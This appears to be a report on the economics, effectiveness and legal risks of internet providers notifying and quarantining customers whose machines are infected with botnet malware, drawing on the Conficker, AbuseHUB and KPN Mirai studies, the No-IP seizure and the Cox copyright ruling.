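### Objections to the Conficker result

The simplest objection is that providers had no reason to act. The infected machines received no orders, so, as with Sality, *b* in the earlier inequality was close to zero. People involved in the German and Dutch schemes told Asghari and colleagues that providers did receive the Conficker data, but some may have judged the infections harmless. The researchers reply that in that case the schemes failed to get providers to act, which is what they measured. They also dispute that the machines were harmless. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a dangerous botnet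 that steals banking details, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The share was 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day.

That reply holds for Conficker, but it doesn't show that the schemes did nothing about botnets that were still sending spam.

Timing is another difficulty. Staff at eco said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before botfrei opened, and most countries' infections peaked around the end of 2010, only months after the opening. The study compares countries with each other, not the same country before and after it started a scheme. At most seven of its 62 countries had a leading scheme, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

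One figure in the study points the other way. Consumer providers' networks held 72 percent of Dutch Conficker infections in 2010 but 37 percent by 2013, so infections on those networks fell by a factor about four times as large as elsewhere in the country. No other country with a scheme saw a comparable shift, and the Dutch providers' own programmes may plausibly have caused it. Finland, where providers, the regulator and the national response team have notified owners since 2005, has also had consistently low infection rates.

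Two North American providers told the researchers that they had warned customers about Conficker on their own initiative. Some customers ignored repeated notices, and others were soon infected again. Licensing rules prevented the providers from distributing a removal tool, so they sent customers to various websites. Both companies still had low infection peaks, which fits the earlier evidence that a provider's own policy matters more than its country's.

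A later study, *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), covered more kinds of malware. It ranked 60 countries by infections per subscriber, with rank 60 the cleanest. The table gives the average ranks for 2015.

| Data source | No scheme | Recent scheme | Mature scheme | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 46 | 32 | 43 | 59 |
| Morto | 41 | 31 | 42 | 52 |
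| GameOver Zeus, ordinary machines | 40 | 37 | 32 | 57 |
| GameOver Zeus, relay machines | 41 | 39 | 34 | 58 |
| ZeroAccess | 44 | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| Spam | 43 | 37 | 42 | 56 |

According to the evaluation's text, countries with mature schemes had lower infection rates. The rankings support this only in comparison with countries whose schemes were recent. The five countries with no scheme, including Britain and Norway, were less infected than the mature group in every data source except Morto. The researchers chose those five because they were about as technologically developed as the others, so differences in wealth don't easily explain the result.

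The Netherlands did very well, but it had also done so before AbuseHUB launched, and its clean-up was already speeding up by then. The evidence that AbuseHUB itself had an effect is inconclusive, according to the evaluation. Its members' share of Dutch infections fell from around 80 percent in 2010 to around 60 percent, but the two figures come from different datasets.

The evaluation attributes these weak results to the small number of notifications. Data from Microsoft's removal tool suggested that about one percent of Windows PCs were infected at any moment, roughly a hundred times the number of customers that the German and Spanish help centres had notified. Some Dutch providers had also limited notifications by waiting until two independent feeds identified the same customer, which protected customers whose machines were clean. But an infected machine typically has less than a one percent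 chance of appearing in two feeds at once, so the rule missed nearly all infections.

### The first-mover problem

A provider that starts cleaning up alone pays for the support calls and may lose annoyed customers to a rival that does nothing. The rival is what economists call a free rider, because it receives less spam and fewer attacks without paying anything. Customers can't easily reward the provider that acts, because they can't see which networks are clean.

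Some Australian internet providers complained to the government's reviewers that educating customers, as the iCode required, brought little commercial return, and that competitors who hadn't signed the code didn't have to do it.

The problem is real but easy to overstate. Some providers, such as the two North American companies, did act alone, and the hundredfold differences in the spam data would be odd if competition held everyone to the same low standard. The fear of angering customers may also be exaggerated. In the survey for the Australian Government, 91 percent of customers who had never had an infection expected their provider to tell them of one within a day, and about 94 percent of customers who had received help found it useful. But these customers were answering questions about notices and advice, and might feel differently about losing their connection.

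A shared code that required every provider to quarantine infected machines would remove only part of the cost of doing so. In the earlier worked example, quarantining one machine cost the provider EUR 39, of which EUR 10 was the risk of losing the customer. The code would remove that EUR 10, because customers gain nothing by switching to a provider that follows the same rules, but the other EUR 29 would remain. A code that accepts an email in place of quarantine wouldn't remove even the EUR 10, because a provider that chose to quarantine could still lose customers to providers that only send emails.

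### Damages and subsidies

Penalties would work on the other side of the inequality, by making inaction expensive. In 2008 Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed to the European Union's network security agency that a provider should pay statutory damages, a fixed sum set by law, if it didn't respond promptly to a report of an infected machine. Moore compares this with the fixed compensation that European airlines owe for cancelled flights. Nobody has to prove how much harm one computer did, which would usually be impossible. If *D* is the penalty and *q* the chance of having to pay it, the provider now acts when

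*b* + *qD* > *s* + *pV* + *fL*

If *b* is zero, costs are EUR 39 and the chance of a penalty is, say, one in ten, the penalty *D* would have to exceed EUR 390. Providers might then disconnect customers to avoid the penalty, including some whose machines were clean.

Moore tried to guard against this by combining penalties with a subsidy. Under his plan for the United States, a provider would be liable for the harm from an infected machine only if it ignored a notification. Government and software companies would pay into a clean-up fund, and each company's share would depend on how many infections had come through flaws in its products. The customer would pay no more than about $20, at a time when the American provider Comcast was charging $89.95 for a technician's help. Customers couldn't be cut off while they were cooperating. The provider would be responsible for removing the infection,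 a job that notice-only schemes leave to the machine's owner.

Germany had already tried a more modest subsidy. Support costs for its botfrei scheme turned out much lower than expected, according to the Dutch evaluation by van Eeten and colleagues. Sending every customer to one public tool also lets providers give clear advice with less legal risk. A provider that recommends a particular program may be liable if it damages the customer's computer, so many give vaguer advice that people find harder to follow.

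Most governments chose a voluntary code. An Australian parliamentary committee had asked for a compulsory one in 2010, but the 2013 review concluded it was too early, partly because providers hadn't supplied the figures needed to judge whether the voluntary code worked. By then the OECD had compared schemes in seven countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States. None of these schemes was compulsory, so providers faced no penalty under them for staying out.

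In 2016, the Dutch evaluation recommended a milder form of pressure, working towards publishing abuse figures so that customers could tell good providers from lax ones. Moore had wanted a public database of infections for similar reasons. Either could turn clean-up into a selling point if customers paid attention. Australia had given the iCode's signatories a trustmark to display for this purpose, but only 3 percent of customers the government surveyed had heard of the code.

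## One European internet provider's quarantine network, measured

The national schemes mostly sent notices, so they give little evidence on quarantine. Better evidence comes from a Dutch provider that let researchers at Delft University of Technology follow the customers it quarantined. Their main papers describe the provider only as a medium-sized European company, but Altena (2018), a co-author who worked with its abuse desk, identifies it as KPN in her master's thesis, *Exploring Effective Notification Mechanisms for Infected IoT Devices*.

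### How the system works

KPN receives a report from Shadowserver at about nine each morning, listing IP addresses found infected the day before. The abuse desk matches each address to a customer, which is easy for most home connections because their addresses rarely change. It checks that the customer hasn't already fixed the problem, then moves the connection into a strict walled garden. A landing page names the infection and explains how to remove it, and KPN emails the customer the same information.

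Quarantined customers can still reach 41 permitted sites (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, 2019). These provide clean-up tools, antivirus software, Microsoft updates, webmail and online banking, and one is a forum for elderly people.

Customers can leave quarantine in three ways. They can fill in a form on the landing page describing what they did, and KPN restores the connection at once. KPN withdraws this option after two quarantines within 30 days. From then on, the customer has to ask the abuse desk, which may want evidence such as a virus scan log. Anyone who does neither gets the connection back after 30 days.

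None of these routes includes a check of the machine. Staff learn that a clean-up failed only when the customer appears in a later Shadowserver report. One customer unplugged an internet-connected camera, but the infected device was a video recorder, and the provider quarantined the customer again.

The abuse desk worked Monday to Friday and started no quarantines at weekends, but a customer quarantined on a Friday who could no longer self-release might have to wait until Monday. Staff chose not to quarantine some victims of ransomware, malware that locks the owner's files for ransom. These victims already know about the infection and may need the connection to recover their files.

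### Customers outside the garden

According to Çetin and colleagues, KPN never quarantined its business or mobile customers, or those of its budget brand. Altena describes the rules as less absolute. The abuse desk emailed business customers, telephoned those who didn't respond, and could block the line as a last resort. In principle, the budget brand's customers faced the same procedure as KPN's own, but staff had to process their cases by hand and seldom had time. Mobile customers changed IP addresses too often for KPN to identify them.

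The garden was also small. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied what seems to be the same one, which could hold only 100 of the provider's roughly two million customers at a time. Malware infections had priority. When the garden was full, the provider emailed customers instead of restricting their connections. It also limited the number of emails about a less urgent problem, servers that customers had left open to misuse, and customers beyond that limit heard nothing.

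### Clean-up after 1,736 quarantines

Between April and October 2017, KPN quarantined 1,208 home customers a total of 1,736 times. In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin and colleagues counted a machine as clean if Shadowserver didn't report the same infection again within 30 days of release. The most common infection was Ramnit, which attacks Windows computers. Conficker, which had appeared almost nine years earlier, still affected 44 customers, and Sality affected 34.

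The table shows the share of customers who were clean after each quarantine, including about 4 percent who later caught the same malware again.

| Way out | First quarantine | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own release | 71% of 805 | 48% of 195 | 41% of 17 |
| Release by staff | 75% of 361 | 63% of 102 | 56% of 114 |
| Automatic after 30 days | 86% of 42 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| All | 73% of 1,208 | 53% of 303 | 56% of 139 |

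About 4 percent of customers went through four or more quarantines, and three people went through seven.

In the first round, customers who could leave quarantine whenever they liked were clean almost as often as those whom staff released. This is useful to a provider because self-release takes almost no staff time. But the comparison may understate the benefit of the staff's help, since customers who turned to staff may have had less skill or more stubborn infections.

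The rates were lower in later rounds probably because the customers who found clean-up easy had already left quarantine. Some customers also seem to have learned to release themselves without cleaning up. In the second round, self-releasing customers who stayed infected typically left after less than four hours, while those who got clean took about eight.

The high cleanup rate among customers whose quarantine lasted the full 30 days is harder to explain. Çetin and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's automatic removal tool may have removed the infections. Altena found another possible explanation. In the group she studied, the quarantine expired for three customers, and interviews revealed that the block hadn't worked properly and they had been browsing as usual. If that was common, the 86 percent partly measures how many infections disappear within a month without any quarantine.

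More than 40 percent of infected customers were clean within a day of the first notice and 70 percent within five days, but 7 percent were still infected after a month. Most quarantines lasted less than a day, though a quarter lasted more than three days.

However, KPN quarantined everyone in the study, so there was no control group to show how many would have removed the malware anyway. The researchers then ran a controlled trial for one kind of malware.

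### The Mirai trial

Mirai infects cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords, and uses them to flood websites with traffic. It normally exists only in the device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. But the password stays the same, so Mirai can infect it again.

From November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers with new Mirai infections to one of three groups. KPN quarantined 40, emailed the same instructions to another 40, and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days. The researchers tracked the infections using decoy devices, Shadowserver's reports and a darknet, which is a set of unused internet addresses monitored for machines that try to contact them. They counted a customer as still infected if the infection reappeared in the three weeks after the 14 days, so the clean-up rates are conservative.

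They compared these customers with three groups that were not part of the random assignment. One group was home customers whom KPN had quarantined earlier in 2017 with an older notice. The other two were customers of the budget brand and customers of the business network, neither of which received a notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
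| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine did better than no notice (p = 0.036), but email made no measurable difference. About 37 of 40 quarantined customers were clean, compared with about 32 of 43 who got no notice. That is a gap of 18 percentage points, but with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 33 points.

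The infection times probably understate the benefit of quarantine. In her analysis of the same experiment, Altena counted a quarantined machine as infected until its release, although it couldn't attack anyone during that time.

More surprisingly, between 58 and 74 percent of infections went away without the customer receiving any notice. Restarts explain part of this. About 37 percent of the infections in the untreated group appeared only once or twice in the darknet data and were gone within an hour. But restarting alone shouldn't keep a device clean. When the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six caught Mirai again, after an average of between 2 and 47 minutes. Yet most of the untreated customers stayed clean for the next three weeks, and only five of the 97 customers who had received the older notice showed signs of infection in the following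 five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

The business network's low rate fits the idea that restarts matter, because companies are more likely to leave their devices on all the time. The business customers also had different devices, including more routers and video-conferencing equipment. The 34-point gap between the business network and the quarantined home customers therefore can't all be credited to quarantine.

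Mirai is also unusually easy to remove. Malware that survives a restart would probably clear up by itself less often, and quarantined customers would find it harder to remove. The trial can't show whether this would widen or narrow the gap between the two groups.

### Email notices and the older landing page

Email probably failed partly because people missed it. When the researchers later interviewed customers, only 8 of the 16 in the email group remembered receiving a notice, compared with all 18 in the randomised quarantine group.

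Email did better in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, which studied 1,688 customers whose open servers attackers could use to flood websites. The provider sent these notices on only one day a week, so chance largely decided who received one. The problem disappeared for 87 percent of quarantined customers, 76 percent of those who received only an email, and just over half of those who heard nothing. But these customers had no malware to remove, and Çetin and colleagues note that many open servers appear only briefly, which inflates all three figures.

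Altena's thesis gives a different reason for doubt, about quarantine itself. She analysed the Mirai experiment before it had finished, with 33 untreated customers and 30 in each of the other two randomised groups. Customers quarantined with a new notice did better than the untreated group, but those quarantined with KPN's older notice did not do significantly better. After 14 days, 89 percent of the older-notice group were clean, against 79 percent of the untreated group, and the test comparing how quickly they got clean gave p = 0.44. The older notice used terms such as "Telnet" and "SSH" without explaining them, while the new one avoided them and gave numbered steps. This could mean that quarantine works only if customers understand what to do.

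More ordinary explanations are possible, however. A control group of 33 is too small to detect a ten-point difference reliably. The older-notice cases came from June to October 2017, before random assignment began, so differences in malware or season may have affected the result. Altena also tracked infections without the darknet, which detected far more of them than her sources did, so she may have counted some infected machines as clean. That could have narrowed the gap between the groups.

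She found a significant difference between the two notices, but Çetin and colleagues found none in the final study, which had larger groups and used darknet data (p = 0.197). The new wording may still have saved staff time, as 20 percent of the customers who received it asked for additional help, compared with 42 percent of those who received the older wording. However, the new notice went out some months later, and news reports about insecure devices may also have made the problem easier to understand.

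### What customers did to get clean

Customers often got rid of the infection without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine for Mirai said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. They took longer than the others, but about 90 percent were free of the infection within two weeks. Around 40 percent of quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5 percent of those who received only an email.

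Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, looked at this more closely. They ran another randomised trial in May and June 2019, at a Dutch provider and its budget brand, which appear to be the same two companies. This time the budget brand's customers could also end up in quarantine. The notice asked for five steps:

1. Identify the devices connected to the home network.
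2. Change their passwords.
3. Restart them.
4. Reset the router to its factory settings.
5. Change the router's password.

The researchers telephoned the customers two weeks later, and 95 of the 177 answered their questions. Of the 50 who had received a notice, 46 had taken at least one of the five steps, but only 12 had taken all five. Nine of the 39 quarantined customers had gone no further than identifying the device. Many had found their own solution, such as disconnecting the device or no longer using it.

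Among the people interviewed, 90 percent of the quarantined customers cleaned up their infections, compared with 51 percent of the untreated group. The 39-point gap is about twice as large as in the first trial. Following the instructions raised the probability of clean-up by 32 percent, but the notice itself had a stronger effect. Other malware on the home network cut the probability by 54 percent.

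The quarantine also gave people a reason to act. When the researchers asked 37 quarantined customers why they had taken the steps, 19 said they wanted their internet connection back. They could have got it back without taking the steps, because customers could release themselves from quarantine by submitting an empty form.

The group that received only an email was too small to show whether email works. A mail server had failed at the larger company, so 43 customers never received their email and the researchers moved them to the untreated group. That left 16 people in the email group, all at the budget brand. Of the eleven who were interviewed, eight also ended up with clean machines, which looks better than the first trial's result.

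### Calls, complaints and cancelled contracts

In the 2018 study of all kinds of malware, 27 percent of customers asked for more help and 7 percent wanted a paid technician. Roughly 10 percent complained about the disruption and 3 percent threatened to cancel their contracts.

Many of the angriest customers ran small businesses on home subscriptions, including shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Their card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close until the connection returned. Several calculated their losses and asked KPN to reimburse them. Çetin and colleagues suggest offering such customers a business subscription at a similar price, which would take them out of the walled garden. That would reduce complaints but move infected machines to the kind of network where infections lasted longest in the Mirai study.

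The Mirai study allows a comparison by group.

| | Email only (40) | Quarantine, new notice (40) | Quarantine, older notice (97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted the help desk | 3 (8%) | 21 (53%) | 44 (45%) |
| Said they couldn't work | 0 | 4 (10%) | 18 (19%) |
| Complained of disruption | 0 | 1 (3%) | 13 (13%) |
| Threatened to cancel | 0 | 1 (3%) | 5 (5%) |

The interviews give some idea of how many customers actually left, rather than just threatening to. When the researchers set out to telephone the 177 customers who had received a notice by either method, four (about 2 percent) had already ended their contracts. Some of them may have left for unrelated reasons, such as moving house.

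Opinions also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first Mirai study, 22 percent of those interviewed volunteered that they were satisfied with how KPN handled the problem, and 12 percent were dissatisfied or angry. In the 2019 trial, Rodríguez and colleagues asked directly what people thought of being contacted about an infection, and 61 percent of the quarantined customers they interviewed were satisfied. Twelve of them wanted a warning before losing the connection.

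### The cost of 100 quarantines

These figures fill in part of the decision rule, in which a provider weighs its own savings against support costs, lost customers and mistakes. Suppose KPN quarantines 100 home customers with Mirai. At the rates in the randomised trial, 92 get clean within two weeks, but 74 would have done so anyway, so quarantine adds 18 clean-ups. Using the business network as the baseline raises the gain to 34, which is better treated as an optimistic figure than as a measured effect.

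About 50 of these customers would contact the help desk. The abuse desk would also receive roughly 117 emails, judging by the 2018 study. The table uses a price of EUR 8 per call, which Van Eeten and Bauer recorded at other providers a decade earlier. The other prices, and the numbers of lost customers and mistakes, are assumptions.

| Item | Number per 100 | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
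| Help-desk contacts | 50 | EUR 8 | EUR 400 |
| Emails to the abuse desk | 117 | EUR 5 | EUR 585 |
| Lost customers | 1 | EUR 200 | EUR 200 |
| Mistaken quarantines | 1 | EUR 500 | EUR 500 |
| Total | | | EUR 1,685 |

This comes to about EUR 17 per quarantine, or EUR 94 for each of the 18 extra clean-ups. With 34 extra clean-ups, it would be EUR 50 each. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the walled garden.

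Society loses little when a customer leaves for a rival provider, but the disruption from quarantine still counts. In the Mirai study, between 10 and 19 percent of quarantined customers said they couldn't work. If we also assume that each of them lost EUR 100, the total would be between about EUR 2,500 and EUR 3,400. Each of the 18 extra clean-ups would then have to prevent roughly EUR 140 to EUR 190 of harm to be worthwhile. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because quarantine also stops attacks from the other machines sooner.

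Much of this money is spent on customers whose devices would soon have been clean anyway. In the untreated group, 60 percent were clean within five days. A provider that waited five days before quarantining anyone would need about 40 quarantines instead of 100. If these worked as well, the cost per extra clean-up would fall from EUR 94 to about EUR 37. The drawback is five more days of attacks from the most persistent infections. Neither trial tested such a delay, and it would make less sense for malware that rarely disappears by itself.

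### The infections that the feed missed

A provider can only quarantine machines it knows about. The researchers' darknet recorded around 150 addresses with Mirai on KPN's home network each day. Shadowserver's report, the only source KPN used to decide on quarantines, listed about a tenth as many.

On a given day, the report lists about ten of every 100 infected addresses. At the trial's rates, quarantining those ten customers would produce about two more clean-ups than leaving them alone. The effect would be larger over several months, because machines missing from one report may appear in a later one. The daily number of infected addresses fell from around 150 to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial, but it is unclear how much quarantine contributed, because KPN had quarantined few customers compared with the number infected and infections often cleared up without help.

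A fuller feed would probably soon have filled the garden, since there were 150 Mirai addresses a day and only 100 places, shared by all kinds of malware. KPN would then have needed a larger garden and more staff to answer the calls.

### Whether weak incentives explain low adoption

The researchers think few providers use walled gardens because the incentives are weak, and Rodríguez and colleagues point to cost and the fear of a customer backlash. But these studies measured customer behaviour, and none surveyed providers or counted how many had a walled garden, so the explanation is an inference. Their data end in 2019 and can't show how common quarantine is in 2026.

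KPN's own choices offer some support for the view that incentives matter. If they do, a provider should be most careful with the customers it most needs to keep, and KPN emailed and telephoned business customers before it considered blocking them. Although KPN was willing to quarantine customers, it kept its quarantine network small and its abuse desk closed at weekends. The exemption for mobile customers is weaker evidence, because it had a technical reason.

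However, the fear of losing customers looks exaggerated. In the worked example, lost customers account for EUR 200 of the EUR 1,685, while calls and emails account for almost EUR 1,000. About 5 percent of customers would have to leave because of the quarantine for their loss to cost as much as the calls and emails, and only about 2 percent of the notified Mirai customers are known to have left for any reason. More self-release and clearer instructions might reduce support costs, and a provider can introduce both without waiting for its competitors.

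## Legal risk: the No-IP seizure and the Cox copyright case

The EUR 500 cost of a mistaken quarantine in the earlier examples was a guess. A mistake that cuts off thousands of innocent customers could cost far more, but an operator that leaves a connection running may be sued by people harmed through it. Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domain names in 2014 shows how far the effects of a disconnection can extend beyond its target. In the Cox copyright case, a jury awarded record companies $1 billion because the internet provider had kept customers online, but the US Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2026.

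### How Microsoft took over No-IP's domains

The Nevada company Vitalwerks runs No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. A customer picks a fixed name, such as example.no-ip.org, and No-IP keeps that name pointing to the customer's home connection when its IP address changes. In 2014 the service had about 18 million users, many of whom needed it to reach security cameras, office computers or small websites. Botnet controllers also used it to stay in touch with machines whose addresses changed.

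Microsoft sued Vitalwerks together with the suspected controllers and asked a federal judge in Nevada for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning the judge heard only Microsoft's side. According to the digital rights group EFF, Microsoft argued that the controllers would move to another service if warned. EFF thought this might justify withholding notice from the controllers, but not from Vitalwerks. Court papers that a reader quoted at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security site, said Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because its free service brought in no known income. In the order, which Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) quotes, the judge found good cause to believe that Vitalwerks itself was breaking a law against the abuse of trademarks in domain names.

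The order required the registries, the companies that keep the master records for endings such as .org, to name Microsoft's DNS servers as the authority for 23 of No-IP's most popular domains. Every look-up for a name under those domains then went to Microsoft. Microsoft planned to discard look-ups for names linked to malware and let the rest through.

The switch took place on 30 June 2014, and the filtering failed at once. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) blames misconfigured servers that couldn't handle the service's usual billions of queries a day. Nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customers lost access to their websites or devices. Microsoft had been targeting about 18,000 names by EFF's count, or 22,000 by No-IP's, so roughly 230 to 280 names stopped working for each one it wanted to block.

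Microsoft told eWeek that a "technical error" had affected "some customers". The company said it had restored all service by six the next morning, which No-IP denied. On 2 July, after No-IP's lawyers contacted Microsoft, the company agreed to have the registries return the domains, and the last one went back the following day. No-IP says service was normal within another 24 hours. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that the last users came back online after nearly a week.

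The two companies then settled. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks "was not knowingly involved with the subdomains used to support malware", and later apologised to the customers. A statement from No-IP (2014) describes two affected customers. A student's newly published mobile game got bad reviews because it couldn't reach its server, and a man lost access to the cameras he used to watch over his ageing father. No-IP's accounts don't mention compensation for either.

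### The risk of cutting off too much

The decision rule treats mistakes as separate events, each costing the operator *L* with probability *f*. That is reasonable for a provider that quarantines one household at a time, but not when many customers depend on the same domain, server or address, because one mistake then affects all of them at once. If each of No-IP's 1.8 million customers had won EUR 10, the total would have been EUR 18 million.

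The No-IP case is still an imperfect guide to what an operator risks, because Microsoft was an outsider that took over another company's entire traffic. The outage came from Microsoft's servers, not from a faulty list of targets. No-IP could have removed the names from its own system without handling any extra queries. The company insists that an email to its abuse team would have been enough, and that many of the 22,000 names were already inactive because it had banned them. No-IP has an interest in saying this, and Microsoft counted more than 7.4 million Windows users as victims of malware that relied on the service, so the ordinary abuse process had hardly solved the problem. But EFF's criticism holds either way, because if No-IP had been in court, somebody would have told the judge how many innocent customers there were.

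The registries complied with the order and made the technical change. EFF doubted that the order could lawfully bind them, because the federal rule on such orders covers only the parties, their agents and people acting together with them. Vitalwerks directed its complaints at Microsoft rather than the registries. When an operator acts on a court order, someone else answers for the decision, which may be one reason operators are more comfortable with takedowns than with quarantines of their own.

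### The $1 billion verdict against Cox

In 2018, Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an American internet provider, because some of its millions of subscribers were sharing copyrighted songs. A monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers to preserve its revenue, although it was willing to cut off customers who didn't pay.

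The lawsuit relied on two forms of secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong. Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Contributory liability, as appeals courts had understood it for about 50 years, applied to someone who knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The second form was more dangerous for providers because a notice gave them knowledge of the infringement, and supplying the connection could count as contributing to it.

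The jury accepted both theories, found Cox liable for the infringement of more than 10,000 works, and awarded roughly $100,000 for each. An award that large was possible because copyright law provides for statutory damages, like those Anderson and colleagues proposed for infected machines.

In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited from the infringement itself, according to Justia's summary, *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024). The court upheld contributory liability but ordered a new trial on damages. Cox appealed to the Supreme Court with the federal government's support. In its reply brief, Cox Communications (2025) described the music companies' position as a "two-notices-and-terminate" rule that would lead to mass terminations.

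On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement and failing to disconnect the customer was not enough to make it liable.

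Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win because the facts didn't show the necessary intent. But they objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). The law professor Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that they would have kept the older test of knowledge and contribution but read it more narrowly than the Fourth Circuit had. By June the Fourth Circuit had sent the case back for judgment in Cox's favour, according to Bloomberg Law (2026). Cox ended up owing none of the verdict, which had been a threat to the industry for more than six years.

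### What the ruling means for infected customers

While it stood, the verdict gave providers a strong reason to disconnect people. Spread over 163,000 notices, $1 billion comes to about $6,100 per notice. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying that is an expected cost of about $610, far more than the EUR 39 that a quarantine cost in the earlier example. The same pressure would have made a provider careless about wrong accusations, which was in effect Cox's point when it warned of mass terminations. Cox had $1 billion at stake, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

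The ruling concerns copyright and doesn't decide whether a provider is liable for damage done by a customer's infected machine. A website owner whose site went down in an attack would normally sue for negligence under state law. The customers' conduct also differs, since Cox's subscribers, or people in their homes, chose to share songs, while the owner of an infected camera has usually just left the factory password unchanged.

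Still, a lawyer defending a provider would certainly cite Cox. If a company isn't responsible for customers it knows are breaking the law, it is hard to see why it should be responsible for customers who are victims. Holland & Knight (2026) suggest that the decision may also block related claims, such as aiding and abetting, and Ochoa expects defendants to invoke it in trademark cases. The Supreme Court had already found in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit over terrorist content, that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they use the service for illegal ends.

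As Ochoa points out, an access provider has nothing to take down when a copyright notice arrives, because the copying has already happened. An infected machine may soon attack again, so a court or legislature would have a better reason to require providers to act against malware than against copyright infringement. Nothing in Cox prevents Congress from creating such a duty. The ruling also doesn't restrict disconnection, so providers have the same right as before to quarantine infected customers.

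### Contracts, guarantees and emergency calls

That right comes mainly from the contract. Internet providers and hosting companies usually include an acceptable-use policy in their terms, which lets them suspend an account that harms the network or other people. Some policies forbid only deliberate misuse, which an infected customer may not have committed. A clause that covers compromised equipment regardless of fault removes most of the doubt.

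Consumer law limits the terms a provider can put in its contracts. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a clause may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. An attack on other machines would probably count as serious grounds. Disconnecting an idle machine, such as one infected with the abandoned Conficker worm, is harder to defend as an emergency.

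Business customers often also have a service guarantee. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so a one-day quarantine would exceed that limit. But many guarantees, including Amazon's for rented servers, exclude suspensions that the contract permits. Where a guarantee applies, the usual remedy is a credit against the monthly fee, not payment for lost business. The shop owners whom KPN quarantined had only home subscriptions, which would make a claim for lost business even weaker.

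Blocking emergency calls is more serious, because someone could die. European telecoms law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable without interruption. In the United States, internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network must be able to deliver 911 calls. A company that sells both broadband and telephone service should therefore let calls through its walled garden. It can often do this because it carries calls separately from web traffic. Customers who rely on another company's calling app are harder to protect, because the provider may not know they use it.

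### The security exception in EU law

The EU's 2015 open internet regulation generally forbids internet providers from blocking or slowing their customers' traffic. It makes an exception for measures needed to protect the security of the network, the services on it, or customers' equipment, but only for as long as necessary. Guidelines from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, give blocking addresses that clearly belong to a botnet as an example of such a measure.

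A well-run quarantine fits within this exception, so the open internet rules are a weak reason for doing nothing. The time limit matters more. KPN's self-release is easy to defend, but it is less clear that the regulation allows a quarantine to last the full 30 days when the machine was clean after one day and the customer never found the form. A provider could reduce that risk by checking the abuse feed every few days and releasing customers who no longer appear in it, though some of them might still be infected.

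### Whether US providers are common carriers

American network engineers sometimes say that an internet provider is a common carrier, a business that must serve the public on equal terms, and so can't choose whom to connect. In January 2026, Mel Beckman told the mailing list of North American network operators that a provider is a common carrier "legally and ethically", like a taxi driver. He was arguing that providers aren't responsible for their customers' insecure devices, but the taxi driver in his analogy could still order a sick passenger out of the cab.

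The claim is wrong for broadband under federal law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified internet providers as common carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and tried to restore the classification in 2024. A federal appeals court struck down that attempt in January 2025. Broadband is now legally an "information service", so the common-carrier duties don't apply to it.

The conclusion would be wrong even if the classification were restored. The 2015 rules protected lawful traffic and "non-harmful devices", and let providers take reasonable steps to manage their networks. FCC rules give a more explicit power to telephone companies, whose status nobody disputes. A telephone company may temporarily cut off a customer whose equipment harms the network, without warning if a warning isn't practicable. It must then tell the customer promptly and give them a chance to fix the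 problem. A walled garden treats an infected computer in much the same way.

### US protection for monitoring, sharing and defence

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies some immunity from lawsuits. The United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss claims against a company for monitoring systems or for sharing and receiving information about threats, if the company followed the Act's rules. An internet provider that receives an abuse feed can therefore rely on this protection.

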